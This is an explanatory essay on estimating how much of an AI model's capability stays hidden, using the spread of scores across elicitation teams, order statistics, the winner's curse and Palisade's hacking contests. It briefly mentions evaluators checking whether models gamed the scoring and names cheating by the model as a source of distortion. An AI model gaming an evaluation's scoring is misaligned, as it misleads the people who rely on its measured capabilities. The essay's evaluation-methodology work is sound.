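# Estimating how much AI capability remains hidden from the spread of scores across elicitation teams

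## What several teams' scores are asked to show

Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of an existing AI model on a task. It includes writing prompts, giving the model tools, letting it try again, and sometimes training it further. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores depend on elicitation as well as on the model, so groups that test the same model on the same benchmark often report different numbers. An elicitation team is a group that elicits a model separately from the others and reports its own score. When several teams have tried, one may ask what can be inferred from their best score, their worst score and the gaps between their scores about the highest score the model could have reached, which no team has measured.

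### Elicitation in practice

A language model on its own only produces text, so to work on a long task it needs a scaffold (some sources call this a harness), which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared four scaffolds (METR, 2026). ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result, and acts again. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the top-rated action. OpenAI's Codex is close to ReAct but has a better file editor, and Anthropic's Claude Code is a loop that can start helper agents. Both companies have tuned these products to their own models.

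Under example elicitation guidelines that METR published in 2024, evaluators first work on a development set of tasks and sort the model's failures by how easily more elicitation would remove them. Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a small fix removes them almost everywhere. For example, a bug may cut off the task instructions, or the model may submit its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. "Real" failures, such as wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs are easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may do harm on another. The evaluators then turn to a separate test set, where they repair any spurious failures and leave the real ones. Finally, they declare that they do not expect another team to improve significantly on their score, and ideally another team then tries to. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this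 way and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with updates into May 2026, describes the later practice. Staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs, and check whether the model had enough budget and whether it gamed the scoring. This takes at least one to two weeks. METR still separates development tasks from test tasks and looks for spurious failures, as it did in 2024. The listed steps don't include a second team that tries to beat the result.

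### Why a score is only a lower bound

A team that reports a score of 52 out of 100 has shown that the model can do at least this much, but not that it would fail the other 48 tasks if another team tested it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that success establishes a capability while failure is weak evidence of its absence, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation was optimal. For example, in the original tests on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71 percent in one attempt and all of them in several. This matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, because they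 often assume that a model cannot do harm with a capability it failed to show.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them, since an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power may get higher scores.

In June, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper bound on what Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could do by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR could not set the bound. Even if the model had failed every task, that would have shown only what it could not do under METR's elicitation. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

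### The ceiling, and why it needs a budget

The ceiling is the highest expected score this model could reach on this benchmark by any permitted method within a stated budget and level of access. Written out:

ceiling (model, benchmark, budget, access) = the largest expected score over all permitted methods

"Expected" means the average over repeated runs, so one lucky run does not raise the ceiling. "Permitted" has to exclude some methods, or a team that can retrain the model might teach it the answers. METR's guidelines, for instance, rule out training a model on the solutions to the test tasks. Access matters because a developer can retrain a model in ways that a customer using a public interface cannot, so the developer's ceiling is at least as high as the customer's. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list the access method,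 settings, tools, inference budget and hardware among the background conditions of an evaluation.

The budget does the most work in this definition. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try. The chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once is 63 percent after 1,000 tries and over 99.99 percent after 10,000. For any chance above zero, enough tries bring this figure close to 100 percent. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows how little such success can mean. A small open model solved every problem in a set of probability problems when it had 8,192 tries at each. The right answers took only 30 different values, so a program that picked one of the 30 at random on each try would hit the right one within 100 tries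 about 97 percent of the time.

Repeated tries do not always lead real models to a right answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the very small model Pythia-160M 10,000 tries at each of a sample of competition-style math problems. The share with at least one right answer rose from 0.27 percent after one try to 57 percent after 10,000. On programming-contest problems, no model in the same family solved anything in 10,000 tries. Ten thousand failures on a problem only put p, the chance of success on a single try, below about 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. Since p could still be above zero, nobody knows whether unlimited tries would solve these problems.

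A team that retries also needs a way to recognize a right answer. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 10,000 tries at each math problem, at least one try was right for 98.44 percent of the problems. The best automatic method they tested for choosing a single answer from those tries was right for 41.41 percent. One model's score can therefore differ by 57 points depending on whether any correct attempt counts or the team must submit one answer. The difference disappears when unit tests or a proof checker can verify each attempt, so the statement of access should include whether a team may consult the checker before it submits.

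Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a task only if the model solves it in at least a chosen share of its tries. A stated budget of k tries has a similar effect, because tasks with a success rate far below 1/k mostly stay unsolved.

The evidence is mixed on how much the exact budget matters. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on its narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the number of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead reports diminishing returns and a plateau in every release period it examines. In METR's February comparison, quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million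 tokens barely changed the preliminary result. Doubling the budget barely changes the ceiling once scores have plateaued, but while they are still rising, as in AISI's tests, a ceiling is a definite number only if its budget is stated.

### What the ceiling is not

A ceiling can be below 100 percent of the benchmark because some tasks may be beyond the model at the stated budget, and some may be beyond anyone. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, another of Brown and colleagues' models, fell short of a full score on a set of school math problems because the answer key contained a mistake.

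The estimate applies to the existing model, not the next one. Further training of the existing model counts as elicitation if the budget and access allow it, but a new model has its own ceiling. Barnett and Thiergart treat forecasting future models as a separate problem that requires extra assumptions, including that weaker warning signs will appear before a dangerous capability does.

The score also does not measure how dangerous or useful a model is in the real world. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. In that case, the score overstates how useful the agents are. Barnett and Thiergart point out that scores can also err in the other direction, because real settings may allow approaches that the test tasks rule out.

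### Five teams and one equation

Take an invented case. Five teams elicit the same model on the same benchmark of 100 tasks, one point per task. Team A scores 52, B 49, C 47, D 41 and E 30. The headroom is the ceiling minus the best score shown so far, here the ceiling minus 52. Each team's shortfall is the ceiling minus its own score. A simple model of what happened is:

score = ceiling − shared shortfall − the team's own shortfall + measurement noise

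The shared shortfall is the part that is the same for every team. It might come from a useful tool that none of them had, a refusal habit that none of them trained away, or a trick that nobody has thought of. A team's own shortfall is whatever it missed beyond that, and neither shortfall can be negative.

Measurement noise is the variation between repeated runs of one setup. METR found that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If the 100 invented tasks behaved like that and each team ran each task once, noise alone would give a score a standard deviation of up to about 3 points, so A's lead over B could be luck.

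Subtracting one team's score from another's cancels the ceiling and the shared shortfall, leaving only differences in the teams' own shortfalls and in noise. The table shows two possible cases without noise.

| Team | Own shortfall | Score if the ceiling is 55 and the shared shortfall 0 | Score if the ceiling is 90 and the shared shortfall 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 52 | 52 |
| B | 6 | 49 | 49 |
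| C | 8 | 47 | 47 |
| D | 14 | 41 | 41 |
| E | 25 | 30 | 30 |

The headroom is 3 points in one world and 38 in the other, and the five scores are identical.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, prove a parallel result for the wording of test questions. They argue that every evaluation is an inference, because anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability already assumes some theory of how the two connect. The usual theory, which comes from human testing, is that a score equals true ability plus random error that averages out. Jo and Wilson add fixed biases to this theory, such as bias from the phrasing of a question. If a benchmark's author phrases all the questions in related ways, adding any constant to the true ability and subtracting it from the phrasing bias gives exactly the same distribution of scores, so the data cannot separate the two.

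They rephrase each question many times, assuming that phrasing biases average to zero over natural wordings. They tried this with seven small open models on eight tasks, and in 38 of the 56 combinations the original wording gave a systematically biased score, by as much as 15 points in either direction. Elicitation shortfalls don't cancel in this way, because by definition no team's expected score is above the ceiling. The average of the five scores is 43.8, and adding a hundred more teams of the same kind would still give an average that is too low. That is a reason to look at the highest scores instead of the middle ones. But as more teams of the same kind join, the best expected score among them rises only toward the ceiling minus the shared shortfall, which is 55 in both columns of the table.

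### What a quick reading assumes

Estimating a ceiling directly from the five scores requires several assumptions about where they came from. One is that the teams worked independently. If A, B and C all started from the same public scaffold, their scores agree partly because they share it, and the effective number of teams (the number of fully independent teams that would provide as much information) may be nearer three than five. Another is that all five teams belong to one population. Team E's 30 could come from a spurious failure in METR's sense, such as truncated instructions, in which case it has no bearing on how well competent teams do.

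This reading also depends on the teams having equal budgets. If A used 50 million tokens on each task and D used 1 million, a slope like the one AISI found could account for much of the gap between them, even if they were equally skilled. The scoring must be comparable too. In METR's February comparison, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and METR had to rescore them. Two teams with identical runs would report different scores if only one of them caught this error.

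### Two opposite intuitions

Even if all those assumptions hold, the example supports two contradictory readings. The top three scores lie within 5 points of each other, which suggests that good teams are reaching the same limit and that the ceiling is near. If 30 more points were available and the teams had searched in different ways, one of them would probably have found some. But the full range is 22 points, which suggests that the result depends heavily on who does the eliciting and that a better team could score much higher.

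Each reading has an obvious weakness. The top scores would also agree if all the teams fell short by a similarly large amount. For example, several teams with the older kind of scaffold might all have put GPT-4 Turbo near 5 percent on those buffer overflows. A wide range may come entirely from low scores at the bottom. Without E's score, the range falls from 22 points to 11 while the best score stays the same.

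Published comparisons also disagree about how much elicitation matters. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites METR's work from 2024 as showing that differences in elicitation changed results on some agentic tasks far more than differences between model versions did. METR's February 2026 comparison of scaffolds found almost no effect. It measured the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time, and recomputed the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. This result fits what Barnett and Thiergart very tentatively suggested in 2024, that later models might depend less on scaffolds.

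This result is weaker evidence that those two models were near their ceilings. A single organization, METR, ran all four combinations on its own tasks and infrastructure, and it thought that small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might moderately help the commercial scaffolds.

The two intuitions lead to different predictions about how a capable sixth team would score. If agreement at the top means that the ceiling is near, the team should score close to 52 or below it, but if the wide range means that much capability remains hidden, the team has a fair chance of scoring far above 52. Open contests such as Palisade Research's hacking competitions supply extra teams. But a sixth team with the same tools and ideas as the first five would miss the same capability they all missed, so we could not tell from its score whether the ceiling was 55 or 90.

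## What the best score predicts about the next team

Five scores are not enough to tell a ceiling of 55 from one of 90, but they support a modest forecast of what a sixth team of the same kind would report. The forecast uses order statistics, which are the scores sorted from lowest to highest, and depends mostly on the highest one.

### The distribution of the best score

Let F(x) be the chance that one team scores x or less. The best of n teams is x or less only if every team is. If the teams are independent and come from the same population, the separate chances multiply:

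chance that the best of n scores is at most x = F(x)^n

Suppose 80 percent of teams would score 50 or less. A single team then has a 20 percent chance of scoring above 50. The chance that the best of five teams scores above 50 is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent, and for the best of ten it is 89 percent. The model and the teams' skill are the same in each case, so a best score means little unless the report also gives the number of teams.

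Machine learning researchers use this formula for hyperparameters, which are settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. In random search, the developer draws settings at random, trains a model with each and keeps the best. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, use F(x)^n to plot tuning curves, which show the best score so far against the number of tries. The random draws are independent by design, but elicitation teams usually aren't, because they share tools and ideas.

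Small samples give very imprecise estimates, even when the draws are independent. Lourie and his coauthors compared two text classifiers using two samples of 25 tries each. In one sample, the estimated curves showed the second classifier overtaking the first after enough tries. In the other, it never did, and there was no sign of this contradiction in the estimates. They therefore built confidence bands that hold whatever the shape of F. For one language model, bounding the best of k tries at 80 percent confidence took about 6.25 times k tries. At that ratio, 50 tries are enough to bound the best of eight, and five tries are enough to bound roughly the best of one.

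A direct calculation for the five-team example gives a similar result. The chance that all five teams fall in the bottom 55 percent of their population is 0.55^5, or about 5 percent. So with 95 percent confidence, team A's score of 52 beats at least 55 percent of similar teams, but up to 45 percent could still score higher.

### How far the best falls short, for three shapes

The upper endpoint is the largest value a distribution can produce. Without noise, the upper endpoint of the teams' scores is the ceiling minus the shared shortfall, so the distances to the endpoint in this part exclude the shared shortfall. How fast the best score approaches the endpoint as more teams are added depends on how scores thin out near it.

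The simplest shape is uniform, with scores spread evenly over a range of width w. One team lands more than d below the endpoint with probability 1 − d/w, and all n do with probability (1 − d/w)^n. Adding this up over every d from 0 to w gives

expected distance from the best score to the endpoint = w / (n + 1)

The n scores divide the range into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the top piece is the gap between the best score and the top of the range. If the range is 30 points wide, that gap averages 5 points with five teams and 2.5 with eleven.

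Under a power law, the chance that a team scores within d of the endpoint is (d/w)^a, where a is the tail exponent. The uniform case is a = 1, and a larger a means that fewer teams get close to the endpoint. The best of n teams tends to reach a score that about one team in n reaches, so n × (d/w)^a is about 1, and d is about w × n^(−1/a). Halving the distance then takes 2^a times as many teams. The table gives the exact expected distances for a range of 30 points.

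| Tail exponent | 5 teams | 10 teams | 20 teams | 40 teams | Teams needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | about 2 times as many |
| 2 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 4.2 | about 4 times as many |
| 3 | 15.0 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 7.8 | about 8 times as many |

For hyperparameters, theory explains the tail exponent. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) starts from the observation that, near the best settings, a model's error rises roughly with the square of the distance from them. Settings whose error is within d of the best therefore lie within about √d of the optimum in each direction that affects the error. If there are g such directions, those settings fill a volume proportional to d^(g/2), so the tail exponent is g/2. The paper calls g the effective number of hyperparameters. Fits to hundreds of training runs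 per model gave g = 2 for three image classifiers and g = 1 for two language models, which means exponents of 1 and 1/2.

If elicitation worked like this, six choices that each mattered would give an exponent of 3, and the best of five teams would leave half the range uncovered. The analogy is loose, however, because teams don't pick their methods at random, and because a slightly wrong learning rate lowers performance only a little, while a missing debugger may cause the model to fail every task that needs one.

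The exponent can also change with the model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that the effective number of hyperparameters falls to one as language models grow. The share of random settings that scored within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of prediction error) of the best result rose from 7.9 percent for a model with 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent for one with 134 million. By the F(x)^n formula, five random tries would include at least one that good 34 percent of the time for the smaller model and 81 percent for the larger one. We therefore can't infer from the number of teams alone how close the best team came to the best possible result.

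A normal distribution has no upper endpoint, so the expected best score keeps rising as teams are added, though each doubling of the number of teams raises it by less than the one before. It is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for 4 teams, 1.42 for 8 and 1.77 for 16. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the integral for the expected score at every rank. On a benchmark with a maximum of 100, a normal distribution can't be exactly right, because it assigns some probability to scores above 100. It may still fit the middle of the scores well, and five scores are far too few to tell it from a power law.

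### Two results that need no shape

A forecast for just one more team requires the teams to be exchangeable, but it doesn't require knowing the shape. Teams are exchangeable if, before the scores come in, any assignment of the same scores to the teams is equally likely, so there is no reason to expect the next team to do better or worse than the earlier ones. The teams need not be independent. For example, both results below still hold if all the teams, including the next one, use the same public scaffold.

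Line up n teams and the next one, n + 1 in all. The top score is equally likely to belong to any of them, so the next team holds it with probability 1/(n + 1). If two teams tie for the top, nobody sets a strictly new best by coming last. Hence:

chance that the next team sets a new best ≤ 1 / (n + 1)

By the same argument, the chance that at least one of k further teams sets a new best is at most k/(n + k).

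The size of the improvement follows from the same lineup. Take the n + 1 final scores and ask how much lower the best would have been without the last team. If the last team was not on top, the answer is zero. If it was, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1), the best would have been lower by the gap between the top two scores. So:

expected gain from the next team = expected gap between the top two of n + 1 teams ÷ (n + 1)

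The uniform case confirms this. If scores are uniformly distributed over a 30-point range, adding a sixth team reduces the expected distance from the best score to the upper endpoint from 30/6 to 30/7, a gain of 0.71 points. The expected gap between the top two of six teams is 30/7, and a sixth of that is also 0.71.

In *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning*, Navon and Bronstein (2022) derive that, for independent draws, the expected gain also equals the integral of F(x)^n × (1 − F(x)) over all scores x. The integrand is the chance that all n earlier teams scored x or less and the next team scored more than x.

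### A sixth team in the example

With five teams, the chance that a sixth similar team beats A's 52 is at most 1/6, or 17 percent. The chance that at least one of five more similar teams beats it is at most 1/2. These figures are averages over all the ways the first five scores could have come out, so the chance in a particular case may differ. For example, no team can beat a best score of 100 out of 100, however few teams have tried.

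The expected gain from a sixth team depends on the gap between the top two scores among six teams, but the example has only five. Leaving out each of the five in turn gives an estimate of what a fifth team adds. The best score falls from 52 to 49 without A and stays at 52 without any other team, so the average fall is 3/5, or 0.6 points. A sixth team should add no more on average than a fifth team does, since it has one more rival to beat. If the top gap stays near 3 points, the expected gain is 3/6, or 0.5 points. In practice, this means no gain in most cases and a gain of a few points in about one case in six.

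All this rests on one observed gap, and other methods give different estimates from the same scores. Navon and Bronstein replace the unknown F with the observed scores. Their formula gives about 0.3 points here, half the estimate from leaving teams out, because it treats 52 as the highest score any team can get. Tuning curves have the same weakness. *Show Your Work* (2019), an earlier paper on such curves, warns that they appear to level off at the best score observed, and makes no claim about what further tries would achieve. Navon and Bronstein also give an error bound for their estimate, which is 6 × √(ln n / n) for n draws on a scale from 0 to 1. For fewer than about 190 draws, this bound is wider than the whole scale.

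Even a perfect estimate of the gain would apply only to the next similar team. The forecast is the same whether the ceiling is 55 or 90, because an exchangeable sixth team has the same shared shortfall as the first five. A team with an untried method is not exchangeable with the others. The Naptime scaffold was not exchangeable with earlier setups, so neither formula would have predicted how greatly it raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows.

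### What the worst score adds

Team E's score of 30 has little effect on these calculations. Removing it leaves four teams, which raises the limit on the chance of a new best from 1/6 to 1/5, and the top gap is still 3.

Team E's low score matters a great deal once someone assumes a shape for the whole distribution. The five scores have a mean of 43.8 and a standard deviation of 8.7, so a normal distribution with those values puts the expected best of 16 teams at about 59. Without E, the mean rises to 47.3, the standard deviation falls to 4.6 and the forecast falls to about 55. If E's setup had been even worse and scored 10, the forecast would be about 70. That is 15 points higher than the forecast without E, even though one team's failure is no evidence that good teams can do better.

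The results on hyperparameters support leaving out low scores when estimating the top. In the 2025 paper, the simple pattern near the optimum covered only the best 34 to 57 percent of random settings in the three main experiments. When the researchers retrained an image classifier 128 times at each of eight settings of varying quality, the spread of results was roughly constant from the third-worst setting upward, but runs of the worst setting varied more and did not form a bell curve.

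A low score can still be informative if the setup behind it worked, because it shows that the choice of method matters on this benchmark. That makes it more plausible that an untried method would matter too. If the setup was broken, the score shows only that. Anthropic describes both cases in an account of the cybersecurity competitions it entered with its model Claude in 2025. In one contest, staff accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands, which hurt its performance. In another, progress was slowest while a researcher typed the tasks into a chat window by hand, and much faster once Claude could use Kali Linux, an operating system with built-in security tools. The outdated tool was a fault, whereas the chat window worked but got less out of the model. Someone has to read the logs to distinguish the two cases, because the scores alone are not enough.

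### Palisade's first competition

Real contests between elicitation teams are rare. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report on two in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, held both in March 2025 with the hacking platform Hack The Box. They were capture-the-flag contests, in which each task hides a secret string that a team submits to prove it solved the task.

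The first, AI vs. Humans, ran for 48 hours and had 20 tasks in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Agents could solve all 20 tasks on their own machines. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, began five days after the first ended and had 62 tasks, which were more varied.

| Agent | Design | First contest, of 20 | Second contest, of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
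| CAI | Custom scaffold, about 500 hours of development | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | Standard Claude Code with a prompt for such contests | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | Claude with tools to read tasks and submit answers | 19 | – |
| imperturbable | Modified EnIGMA scaffold and Claude Code, 17 hours of development | 19 | – |
| Cyagent | – | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | – | 14 | – |
| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade's earlier research agent | 14 | 2 |
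| Palisade Aider | The coding assistant Aider | – | 3 |

The design given for FCT is based on the assumption that FCT was Anthropic's own entry. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 19 tasks and finished 30th, which is FCT's place in Palisade's table. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 tasks, whereas Palisade lists seven agents, four of which solved 19.

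The effort behind the tied scores varied widely. CAI's developers spent about 30 times as many hours as imperturbable's, and Palisade's Claude Code entry used a standard product with a suitable prompt. At first glance, the four different approaches all stopping at 19 would suggest that they reached the model's limit. The formulas seem to support this, since the gap between the top two scores is zero, leaving out any one agent leaves the best score at 19, and the estimated gain from another agent is zero.

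But the test had only one task left to solve. Anthropic says every AI team failed it, so even an agent far better than the others on harder tasks could have scored at most 20. Hack The Box guessed that the task required reading a program's memory while it ran or decoding its heavily scrambled code, but could not confirm either. The tied scores are consistent with a shared shortfall, such as a missing tool, and with a task above the ceiling, meaning beyond the models' ability.

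The contest ranked tied teams by speed, which is also weak evidence about the ceiling. A researcher at Anthropic who was moving into a new apartment started Claude 32 minutes late. Without the delay, Claude would have come first among the AI teams instead of fourth.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by CAI's developers, mistakenly takes the cluster of AI scores as a sign that current agents had "reached a performance ceiling" on standard tasks of this kind. The same paper reports a later contest among 155 AI teams, in which CAI solved 41 of 45 tasks and finished 1,925 points ahead of the runner-up. This result shows that a longer test can separate agents at the top, but it doesn't prove that the agents in March differed in ability, because CAI had changed in the meantime.

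Ties at the bottom of a test would mislead in the same way. In April 2025, Claude solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a much harder contest. If five teams had all scored zero there, the top gap and the estimated gain would again be zero.

Palisade had tried to avoid this problem by choosing a difficulty at which it expected AI to solve about half the tasks, based on how React&Plan did on older ones. But React&Plan itself solved 70 percent, and five of the other six agents beat it. Under the formula, the next team has up to a 50 percent chance of beating a single earlier team, so one in-house agent was always a weak guide to how hard the test should be.

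### Palisade's second competition

The best score in Cyber Apocalypse was well below the maximum, and the four agents' scores of 20, 5, 3 and 2 look like strong evidence that elicitation matters. Taken at face value, the 15-task gap between the top two scores implies that a fifth agent would raise the best score by an expected 15/5, or 3 tasks.

The three low scores all came from Palisade, whose scaffold could not interact with external machines. About two thirds of the tasks required this, so Palisade's agents could attempt only about 21. Its Claude Code entry solved 5 of those, about 24 percent, while CAI solved 32 percent of the full set. The two percentages cover different tasks and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the 15-task gap came from the scaffold's limitation rather than from a difference in skill at eliciting the model.

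The fault also breaks exchangeability. Another agent on Palisade's scaffold would probably have scored in the low single digits, and an outside agent with a working connection would have come from a different population. Without the three faulty entries, the only usable score is CAI's 20. We can't compute a gap from one score, and the next team without the fault has at most an even chance of beating 20.

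CAI's score of 20 may be well below what its scaffold could reach. In *CAI* (2025), the agent's developers report that they stopped it after three hours in both contests, although each lasted for days. It is hard to say how much this lowered its score. In a contest run by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 tasks in the first hour and only two more over the next two days. In a contest on industrial control systems later in 2025, CAI had 11,700 points after seven hours and 18,900 after 20. CAI also had some human supervision in the first contest, which its developers describe as minimal, so the teams did not all work under the same rules.

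### Different models behind the scores

The equation score = ceiling − shortfalls + noise assumes that every team elicits the same model, but Palisade let teams choose their models. Several entries ran on Claude, and Hack The Box mentions OpenAI's o1 alongside it. CAI's developers name Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the Hack The Box exercises they did before the contests, but not for the contests themselves. Palisade ran both React&Plan and Claude Code, but their scores of 14 and 19 may still differ because of the scaffold, the model or both. Each model has its own ceiling, so the spread of scores reflects differences between models as well as differences in elicitation.

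The remedy is to run every agent framework with every model. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) does this with four frameworks and three Claude models, testing all 12 combinations on the same set of new tasks. Each model's four results then differ because of the frameworks and noise. By the 1/(n + 1) rule, a fifth framework of the same kind has at most a one in five chance of setting a new best score for that model.

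## How noise, flawed tasks and cheating distort the top score

The forecasts for a sixth team treated every reported score as accurate. The best score is usually below the ceiling, because even the best team fails to elicit some of the model's capability. But it also tends to overstate what that team's setup can do, because the top team is often lucky as well as good. Cheating by the model and mistakes in the tasks distort the score further.

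### The winner's curse

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) defines the winner's curse as the upward bias in the observed performance of whichever candidate did best. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever overestimated the prize the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the winning bid averaged $10.01.

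Suppose eight equally good teams would each average 45 over many runs, and a single run has a standard error of 5 points. The expected best of eight draws from a normal distribution is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 1.42 × 5 = 7 points too high, or 52 instead of 45. If the ceiling were 50, this score would exceed it, so a noisy score is a lower bound on the ceiling only after subtracting an allowance for luck. A ninth equally good team would raise the best score by another 0.3 points on average without revealing any new capability.

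If the teams differ in skill, part of the winner's lead is real. When both skill and noise follow normal distributions,

expected overstatement = m × e² / √(e² + s²)

where e is the standard error of a run, s is the standard deviation of the teams' true averages, and m is 1.42 for eight teams. With e at 5 points, the overstatement is 7.1 points if the teams are equal, 5.0 if s is 5, and 3.2 if s is 10.

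*Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomized experiments, distinguishes between two gaps, one between the winner's estimate and its own true average, and the other between that estimate and the true average of the best option. In elicitation, even the team that is truly best may be far below the ceiling, so correcting the top score for luck makes it more accurate but usually moves it further from the ceiling.

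### Luck in the runs and luck in the tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured run-to-run noise on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using ten runs for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature (a setting for how randomly a model picks its words). The highest and lowest runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviations were mostly between 1 and 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the noise. Scores vary more on smaller tests. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two runs of the same model at temperature zero scored 60 and 25 percent on one web development project. The grader can add noise too. *Veritas* (2026) found that in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark graded by a language model, the verdict changed on identical input for 72 of 500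 tasks.

There is also luck in which tasks the benchmark's author happened to include. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits the variance of a score into these two sources:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average run variance within a task) / number of tasks

If the chosen tasks happen to be easy for the model, every team's score goes up. Yang and Chen (2026) point out in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that difficulty shared by all competitors cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Shared difficulty therefore can't determine which team wins, but luck in the runs can. Some tasks may suit one team's tools better than another's, but on a fixed benchmark that is a real advantage.

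The usual binomial error mixes the two sources. It treats every task as a toss of the same coin, and for 100 tasks with an average success rate of 50 percent it gives 5 points. If task i has its own success rate pᵢ and the average rate is p, the number of tasks solved in a run actually has variance

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = n × p(1 − p) − Σ (pᵢ − p)²

The first term on the right is the binomial variance. The second is the spread in difficulty, which stays the same from run to run and must be subtracted. Suppose a third of the 100 tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest have even chances, as in the earlier example based on GPT-5. The standard error is then only 2.9 points, and the best score from eight equal teams is about 4 points too high instead of 7. For the standard error to be 5 points, all 100 tasks would need to have even chances, or the benchmark would need to have only about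 33 tasks in this mixture. Bjarnason's data show a similar difference. The model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5 percent with a simple scaffold. The binomial formula gives an error of 2.2 points for that score, but the standard deviation across its ten runs was 1.1.

The binomial figure instead measures how much the score would vary if the model were run again on a different set of similar tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that this variation is what matters for most benchmarks, because people care more about the underlying ability than the particular questions. But for a ceiling on a named benchmark, the smaller error is the right one.

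### Correcting for luck

The simplest remedy is to run the winner's setup again and report only the new score. In the example with eight equal teams, this would lower the top score from 52 to 45 on average. Averaging the old and new scores would remove only half of the error. If every team averaged six runs from the start, the overstatement would be 2.9 points instead of 7.1. Comparing teams task by task also helps. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by 11 points for statistical significance if each has a separate error bar, but only by 2 to 4 points with paired comparisons and averaged runs.

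Reruns on the same tasks reveal only part of the gain from tuning to the test. A team that tries 50 equally good prompts on the test tasks and keeps the best will gain about 6.5 points from luck if the standard error is 2.9, and a rerun will reveal that. But the team may also have found a prompt that works only on these tasks, and that gain will appear in every rerun. Held-out tasks, which no team saw during development, can reveal it. The other teams have to be tested on them too, since the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones.

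Without new runs, an analyst can shrink each score toward the mean of all the teams:

estimate = mean + (1 − noise variance / total variance) × (score − mean)

For teams A to E and a standard error of 2.9, this lowers A's score from 52 to 51.1. Without team E, noise accounts for a larger share of the spread, and A's estimate falls to 50.2. Team E's low score, caused by a broken setup, therefore makes the top score look more reliable. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) warns that such methods are sensitive to the analyst's assumptions about the population, and five scores provide little information about it.

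### Counting submissions as well as teams

If eight equally good teams each make five private attempts and report only their best, the top score is the best of 40 attempts. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the top score will be about 11 points too high on average, but a reader who counts only the teams will correct for about 7.

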